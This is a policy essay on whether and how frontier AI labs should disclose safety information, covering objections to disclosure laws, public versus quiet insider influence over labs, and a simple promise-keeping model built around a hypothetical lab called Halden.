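Companies may accept disclosure because it burdens them less than other regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, while the disclosure law that followed required little more than the leading labs were already doing. Politicians who have voted for such a law can tell worried constituents that the problem is under control.

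However, the order of events in California doesn't show that disclosure replaced other regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before anyone had drafted the disclosure law that succeeded it, so the realistic alternative to that law in 2025 was probably no law. Illinois then passed a law requiring outside audits, which suggests that legislators remain interested in regulating AI after disclosure laws pass.

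The labs have also asked for more than disclosure. According to Ya Libnan, Amodei's November essay suggests letting the government block training or releases, and requiring a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs having to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. A company that wanted disclosure only to avoid regulation would have little reason to make such proposals. Still, the proposals place no burden on the labs until Congress acts on them, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

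Preemption is the most likely way for disclosure to block stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, would bar states from requiring more than its federal duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Campaigners can respond by supporting a federal disclosure law only if it lets states go further. They can also ask for consequences in the same bill, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a required test. Whether they get either depends on their influence in Congress, so better drafting can't fully answer this objection.

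### Who can afford to report

Writing reports takes up the time of people who could otherwise be making models safer. Reports also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If a lab spent $2 million a year on required reports, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 0.4% for one that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $20 million.

California and New York have largely dealt with this by limiting their main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. The European Union's rules could burden small developers more, because the AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, regardless of its developer's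 revenue. The Code of Practice does allow small companies to comply in simpler ways.

In November, David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, made a broader complaint about Amodei's plan. He said it had fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" but wouldn't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use. He was talking about the whole plan, including audits, evaluators based inside labs and the waiting period. All of these would cost far more than publishing a report, so his complaint is weaker against disclosure alone. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Size thresholds protect start-ups but exempt most of those models.

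Some disclosures would be a burden even for a large lab. The best tests of whether a model can do AI research take a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting the scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They expect this to be manageable because labs already publish such scores when they release a model. But they note that the best models may be nearing the maximum score on these tests, in which case outsiders will learn less from the scores for the same effort.

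### What each objection rules out

The objections are often put forward together, as if they all supported secrecy, but they count against different things.

| What it counts against | Objection |
|---|---|
| All disclosure, even to a regulator in confidence | Reports take time away from safety work |
| | Managers may avoid tests whose results they would have to report |
| | Politicians may accept disclosure in place of stronger rules |
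| Public disclosure | Technical details help attackers |
| | Rivals may learn a lab's plans and speed up |
| | The frankest lab gets the worst headlines |
| Badly designed disclosure | Labs improve their documents instead of their models |
| | Readers see facts they can't interpret |
| | Small companies bear costs meant for large ones |

None of the objections that apply to all disclosure is strong enough to justify disclosing nothing to anyone. A frontier lab can afford the staff that disclosure requires, and a law can name the tests the lab must run. The worry about weaker rules is more serious, but it is a reason to oppose particular bills, especially those that would override state law.

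The objections to public disclosure justify keeping particular facts secret, such as how to attack an encryption algorithm, but they don't justify secrecy about whole subjects. A lab can withhold a method and still tell the public that it found a weakness, whom it told and when it expects to say more. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their December statement that they had found a weakness and whom they had told, but they gave no date for publishing the rest.

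## If public influence is limited, should people accept that or still demand transparency?

Labs could disclose much more than they do without helping attackers or rivals, but some people doubt that more disclosure is worth demanding. So far the public has changed labs' procedures and side businesses much more than their core decisions. If that won't change, people might do better to accept it and put their effort elsewhere.

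The view that people should accept limited influence combines a prediction that the public will go on having little influence over when and how fast labs train and release frontier models with a judgement that this is acceptable. Evidence about elections and boycotts can support the prediction, but it can't show that anyone ought to be content with it. A woman who lives below a dam may be sure that its owner will ignore her complaints, but she can still reasonably object, and she has a good claim to know what the last inspection found.

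### The case for acceptance

Very few people make the most important decisions about AI. In 2023 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier complained in The Dominion Post's *The societal disruption of artificial intelligence* that a couple of dozen researchers had taken it upon themselves to build ever more advanced models. Someone who only wants results could conclude that persuading one of these few decision-makers may achieve more than persuading a million voters.

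AI also moves faster than elections. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites two studies that found the leading models' capabilities doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would double six times, a 64-fold increase, during a two-year term of Congress. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran of campaigns on inequality and carbon emissions similarly argues that there probably isn't time for a campaign against both companies and governments at once, because such campaigns are slow at best.

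Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI politics, has made the fullest case for keeping the public out of these decisions for now. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that once AI becomes a major political issue, older grievances will drive AI policy. He expects people to blame AI if unemployment rises for any reason, and politicians to attach AI to whatever they already campaign on. A bill's chances would then depend more on the economy than on its merits. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties did this in February, presenting AI as a fight over jobs, energy costs and corporate power. The midterms partly supported his argument, since voters' clearest target was data centers.

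Leicht thinks that rules on frontier safety need to be precise, because a rule that is nearly right can do harm. Heavy-handed limits on releases, for example, could lead labs to keep their best models for internal use, where outsiders have even less control over them. In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he adds that popular movements need simple demands they can repeat for years, while the right demands on AI keep changing. His examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, both of which he considers unworkable today. He seems right about the pause, but his view of the threshold seems too strong, since European law still uses it to decide which models get extra scrutiny.

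Leicht also fears that a mass movement would waste advantages that safety campaigners already have. Politicians treat calls from voters as a sign of a wider mood. If they learn that wealthy donors organised some of the calls, they may discount the genuine ones too. Extreme supporters can also discredit careful experts. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, and the article points out that decades of climate activism produced little violence of this kind. But having to condemn such attacks draws some of the audience's attention away from a group's message.

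The alternative is quiet persuasion. Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on how models work internally, told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers can have a lot of influence as neutral technical advisers whom senior people trust. They earn that trust partly by saying when a supposed danger is exaggerated. They also need to offer methods that are cheap, don't block harmless requests and fit into the company's existing software. Managers accept finished code much more readily than a request for their engineers' time.

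Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, works in a similar way from outside the companies. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argues that people who want small, inexpensive changes should usually ask the companies directly instead of persuading a poorly informed public to demand them. Lab staff know the subject well enough to catch a bad argument, so anyone trying to persuade them has to keep learning. Someone who addresses the public has to compete for attention and may become careless about details.

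None of these writers argues that the public should never have a say. Leicht says the democratic objection worries him greatly. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their terms, and voters can then judge the results. He would like representatives to have until at least the 2028 presidential election. He suggests that until then, campaign groups on both sides could use their money to keep politicians from making frontier safety an election issue.

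This is a reasonable description of how representative government handles most technical subjects, but that approach works less well if some decisions can't be undone. If McGuire is right about the speed of progress, labs could make their most dangerous choices before 2028, and voters would be judging those choices too late to reverse them. Leicht also wrote in April, before the summer's security incidents and the midterms. Politicians would now find it much harder to keep AI out of public debate, and his own advice for subjects that are bound to attract attention is to prepare good policies in advance.

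Leicht's argument also gives no reason for labs to keep secrets from the government. Representatives who are supposed to work out a solution in peace need to know what the labs are building and what has gone wrong. Someone could accept everything he says about mass movements and still want a law that makes labs report to Congress.

### The claim of people who bear the risk

The most direct argument against accepting limited influence is that people have a claim to a say in decisions that endanger them. Wiblin applies this to Anthropic's draft bill, objecting that a few people at one company, the commerce secretary and a single judge shouldn't decide whether to gamble with everyone's lives. Tech Policy Press' *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* goes further, arguing that a company's board, however well designed, can't represent the societies its products will transform,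 and that people should decide together whether to build such systems at all. It cites human cloning as evidence that societies can hold back a technology when they choose to.

Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that, taken literally, this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. A bakery that raises its prices affects its customers, but few people think they should vote on the price of bread.

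A narrower version avoids this problem. The claim is strong when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, and when people can't avoid it by their own choices. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon qualifies, since the victims may never have used it, but a new voice for a chatbot doesn't. Widespread use of AI doesn't mean that people have agreed to such risks. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter hasn't consented to the dangers of a model OpenAI has yet to announce, and cancelling their subscription wouldn't remove those dangers.

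Even a strong claim doesn't give anyone a veto. If each person could forbid a risk, one objector among eight billion could stop any new medicine or power station. People who don't want AI to slow down share the claim too. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an online debate that included several lab employees, an OpenAI contributor opposed a pause partly because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might discover also has a stake in the pace of development. The principle therefore supports giving a representative body some authority over the decision, but it doesn't settle what that body should decide.

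People have a claim to information even when nobody offers them a say. If they know about a danger, they can prepare for it, object to it or vote differently next time. Their claim also can't depend on their power to enforce it, or a company could escape its obligations by ignoring people until they gave up. The claim covers what the risk is and who is responsible for it, but not details that would put the same people in more danger.

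### How resignation can fulfil itself

Predicting that the public will have little influence can also help make it true. In the same online debate, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that a worldwide halt to such work for several decades would be substantially better than the present course. The employee would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way, but didn't expect them to act on it. If many people at other labs reason like this, they all stay, and each sees the others staying as evidence that nobody else would have left.

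The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on such expectations. Suppose 100 researchers at Halden, the hypothetical lab, are considering an open letter. One will sign whatever the others do, another will sign once there is one signature, a third once there are two, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs 99. All 100 end up signing. Now suppose the second researcher needs two signatures instead of one. Only one researcher signs, even though 99 of the 100 are as willing to sign as before.

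An outsider who saw the failed letter would wrongly conclude that Halden's staff were content. An anonymous staff survey in Halden's risk report could correct that mistake. It could also show the researchers what their colleagues thought, which might be enough to restart the letter. Granovetter's model shows that weak influence today is poor evidence of how people would act if they knew what others thought. It doesn't justify general optimism, because most small protests start with too few willing people and stay small.

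A 2025 prediction shows how hard this is to judge from inside a lab. A lab researcher in the online debate said it would be a shock if more than 50 lab employees publicly called for everyone, including their own company, to stop. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI drew far more signatures than that, but it didn't ask for a stop, so the prediction may still be correct as worded. Still, anyone who took it to mean that lab staff wouldn't speak out together would have been badly wrong.

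### Why insiders need outside pressure

Quiet persuasion works best on changes that cost a company little. Managers need a reason to make expensive changes, and the prospect of public anger can give them one. An adviser who asks for a delay can then point to the staff and customers the company might lose if it refuses.

Leicht accepts more of this than his titles suggest. He tells AI companies that if they refuse every compromise, they will force safety advocates to rouse the public and end up with worse regulation. He says populism can push both sides into an agreement before the politics turn ugly. The quiet negotiations he proposes therefore depend on the possibility of public outcry. If companies were convinced that voters would never care, they would have much less reason to negotiate.

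Nanda's account also supports this. He values safety frameworks because they create what he calls "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early warning level for hacking ability, people across Google DeepMind became interested in preparing safeguards before a model reached the level that would require them. The safety team didn't have to make the whole case again, because the company had already accepted the threshold. A published threshold is harder to move than a private one, since managers who want to change it have to consider how people outside the company will react.

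Participants in the online debate disagreed about how far staff should go in speaking out. One researcher thought that public calls for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence at work. Another replied that silence contributes to "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because politicians look to the labs for signs of danger, see none and conclude that the situation is under control. Both could be right, since an outspoken researcher may lose influence at work while making it easier for politicians to act. Outsiders can't easily measure either effect.

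Quiet persuaders should have to meet the same standard of proof as campaigners. Nanda explains how a trusted adviser gains influence, but there is little evidence in the interview that such advisers have changed major decisions. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has expressed doubts to the same interviewer about technical staff who join labs hoping to influence management, because they spend most of their time on research and may lack the political skills. Nanda partly agreed, and said most people on safety teams help by producing good research for the few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the company. Quiet successes may be common, but they leave little evidence for outsiders to check.

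### How quickly influence can grow

Present influence may also be a poor guide to the future. McGuire notes that AI policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election and, when he wrote, didn't appear in Gallup's list of voters' most important problems. He expects it to be the top issue in 2028, and it already mattered to many voters in the 2026 midterms.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argues that new technologies such as cars and television often follow the same course, in which promoters advertise the benefits, problems accumulate, and the public demands rules. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* gives a reason the demand for rules could come suddenly. People haven't yet seen the kind of system that safety researchers worry about most, so their opinions of chatbots reveal little about how they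 would react to it.

Many people may not have heard the arguments. Alfour (2026) makes this claim about both the public and policymakers in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*. Alfour devised the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a British campaign group, and so has a stake in this explanation. The group has since found that it can reach large audiences through other people's channels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow received 1.8 million.

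However, public concern about AI doesn't always turn into votes or pressure on the labs. Transformer reports that extinction ranked last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group in a 2025 survey. A march on the labs in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks safety campaigners should join people who are angry about jobs, surveillance and data centers, because Congress will listen to whichever groups organise. Leicht fears that these allies would push the campaigners' original concern aside. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that many people doubt striking screenwriters, data center opponents and superintelligence researchers could agree on a single aim, because they have so little in common.

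Public influence could therefore grow quickly, but not in the direction that safety campaigners want. That uncertainty is a reason to collect and publish information now. If the public gains power over the labs after an accident, being able to find out what each company promised and did will help people use that power better.

### A model of promise-keeping

A simple model shows when disclosure changes what a lab does. Suppose Halden has promised to let an outside evaluator test each model before release. Keeping the promise costs Halden an amount *c*. If Halden breaks it, the chance that outsiders find out is *p*, and they can then impose a loss of *L* through fines, lost customers, resignations or stricter laws. A company that cares only about these costs will keep its promise when

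*p* × *L* ≥ *c*.

The left side is the loss Halden can expect from a breach. The figures below are invented and could stand for millions of dollars. The cost of keeping the promise is 50 throughout.

| Chance that a breach becomes known | Expected loss when *L* = 40 | Expected loss when *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4, so Halden breaks the promise | 20, so Halden breaks the promise |
| 0.5 | 20, so Halden breaks the promise | 100, so Halden keeps the promise |
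| 1 | 40, so Halden breaks the promise | 200, so Halden keeps the promise |

If outsiders can impose a loss of 200, disclosure can determine whether Halden keeps its promise. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 is enough to make Halden keep it, because the expected loss reaches 50, the amount Halden must spend to keep the promise, when *p* is 0.25. But if outsiders can impose a loss of only 40, even full disclosure won't work, because Halden would rather lose 40 for certain than spend 50.

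Transparency and influence therefore strengthen each other. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 80 to Halden's expected loss if *L* is 200, but only 16 if *L* is 40. Raising *L* from 40 to 200 adds 80 if outsiders have an even chance of discovering a breach, but only 16 if they have one chance in ten. Sceptics are right that a weak public gets less direct benefit from disclosure, but a powerful public also gets little benefit from its power if it can't see what the labs are doing.

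Anthropic's dropped pause commitment resembles the bottom left of the table, because everyone could know about it and the company lost almost nothing.

But disclosure can change *L*. A report that Halden skipped a test might persuade some of its researchers to leave, give a court evidence or lead legislators to increase a fine. Suppose that two years of such reports raise *L* from 40 to 120. With *p* at 0.5, Halden's expected loss is now 60, so it keeps its promise. The first reports would have looked useless. Disclosure could also lower *L*, if people get used to bad news or take a long report as proof that someone is dealing with the problem.

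The cost of keeping a promise also varies, and is usually highest for core decisions. In June 2026 the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that labs recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If Halden expects to earn 400 at an even rate over 20 weeks, delaying the release by six weeks could cost it as much as 120. With *L* at 200, outsiders would then need at least a 60% chance of discovering a breach, compared with 25% for the cheaper promise.

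The model so far assumes that outsiders never punish a lab that has kept its word. In practice they might. Suppose Halden faces a 30% chance of losing 200 even if it keeps its promise, because people distrust all AI companies or blame it for something a competitor did. Keeping the promise now costs 50 plus an expected 60, or 110 in total, while breaking it still costs an expected 100. Halden breaks it. If *q* is the chance of undeserved punishment, the condition becomes

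(*p* − *q*) × *L* ≥ *c*.

This makes Leicht's worry about misdirected anger more exact. Public hostility influences a lab's conduct only if careful labs suffer less from it than careless ones. In August, Dario Amodei called the hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in a statement that Willison quoted. He said ordinary people suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are always looking for new ways to cheat them. If people suspect every lab equally, their anger gives no lab a reason to behave better. Good disclosure can help by showing which labs kept their promises. This lowers *q* as well as raising *p*. People who fear volatile public anger therefore have another reason to want accurate information made public.

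The model leaves out a good deal, including the possibility that managers keep promises because they believe in them. If Halden's managers value keeping this one at 60, they will keep it even if nobody is watching. But outsiders can't easily tell sincere managers from strategic ones, and a sincere founder may have a less sincere successor. Halden can also withdraw a promise before breaking it, or make fewer promises. A higher expected loss makes both options more attractive, which is one reason to put the most important duties into law.

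Disclosure also has drawbacks, such as taking up staff time and helping rivals. If these drawbacks total 30 and *L* stays at 40, people lose 30 and Halden's conduct doesn't change. The calculation also assumes that somebody can punish the lab afterwards. For a large enough catastrophe, a fine or a boycott would come too late, so it matters more whether someone can stop the lab beforehand.

### Four strategies

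The same terms help to compare what people might do about a lab they can't control.

| Strategy | What it changes in the model | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet persuasion | Lowers the cost of a promise, or makes managers care more about it | People who think lab leaders mean well and that cheap improvements remain |
| Demands for disclosure | Makes breaches easier to discover and undeserved punishment rarer | People who think someone can penalise a lab, or soon will be able to |
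| Demands for binding rules | Raises the loss from a breach, and makes rivals bear the same cost | People who think competition drives the danger and voluntary promises won't hold |
| A combination | All of these | People who are unsure which limit matters most |

Quiet persuasion suits someone who thinks labs neglect safety measures mainly because they are busy or don't know how to apply them. If Nanda's team can cut the burden of a safeguard from 50 units to 15, Google DeepMind may adopt it without outside pressure. Persuasion is much less effective when both sides understand the safeguard and the company doesn't want to accept the burden. It also depends on judging people correctly. Shlegeris concedes that people who work this way have had substantial trouble with supposed allies misleading them, and that working inside a lab poses serious risks to a person's judgement.

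Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, are much less trusting. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, they write that at least one of them has dealt with each of the leading lab heads, and that only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has consistently kept his word. They say they have low confidence in this ranking, and outsiders can't check private dealings. But someone who shares their view would put little weight on advice a company can ignore or a report it writes about itself.

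Demands for disclosure make most sense for people who think labs break or weaken promises without anyone noticing, and that customers, staff or regulators would respond if they knew. They also suit people who aren't yet sure what the rules should be. A legislator who doesn't know whether internal use or public release is more dangerous can ask for information about both before restricting either. Disclosure is a poor choice for someone certain that *L* will stay low, unless they value it for another reason, such as a belief that people at risk are owed information about the danger.

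Binding rules can help even when the public is fairly weak, because a careful lab loses less business when its rivals have to be careful too. Suppose keeping its promise costs Halden 50, of which 30 is business lost to less careful competitors. A rule that covers every lab removes that 30 and leaves a cost of 20. If the chance of discovery is 50%, a loss of only 40 is then just enough to make Halden comply. But someone has to pass the rule first and enforce it on every competitor, including those abroad.

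The case for binding rules also depends on trusting the people who would hold the new power. Wiblin supports stronger powers to stop a lab, but warns against putting AI companies under the same people who control the military and the intelligence services. Leicht worries more about badly drafted rules than about abuse of power. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a national moratorium on new data centers until strong regulations are in place, and he thinks this is a bad idea and that their version of it is ineffective. Someone who expects most popular legislation to look like that will prefer to wait, but may accept a clumsy rule if they expect a disaster in the meantime.

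Combining the strategies is appealing because each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. For example, an evaluator could discover that a lab broke a promise, staff and journalists could put pressure on the lab over it, and an adviser inside the company could propose a remedy that is easy to adopt. Different people can do these jobs. Shlegeris attributes some of his disagreement with more radical campaigners to specialisation, and says he is excited about many of their projects.

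The parts can also interfere with each other. A lab may stop confiding in an evaluator whose allies are blockading its office. Leicht cites research on environmental protest suggesting that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when people can clearly tell the two apart. He doubts people could do that in AI safety, where a few donors fund much of the work. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, and names Encode, the youth group behind California's safety bills, as a good example.

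Leicht's account of the fight over preemption suggests another way to divide the work. The coalition that defeated the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 ranged from musicians in Nashville to listeners of Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme. Its members agreed on little except opposing the ban, and they have since struggled to agree on what the law should require. Mass pressure may therefore be most useful for blocking measures, such as a federal law that cancels the states' disclosure rules, while smaller groups with more expertise work out what labs should have to report.

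The choice also depends on how much time people think is left. Disclosure works slowly when it must first increase the public's power, by informing voters before an election or giving a court evidence for a trial. Someone who expects the decisive training runs within a year would put more effort into advising the people who will approve them and preparing for a sudden public outcry. Someone who expects the important decisions to be spread over a decade has more reason to start by demanding disclosure, even if the first reports change nothing.
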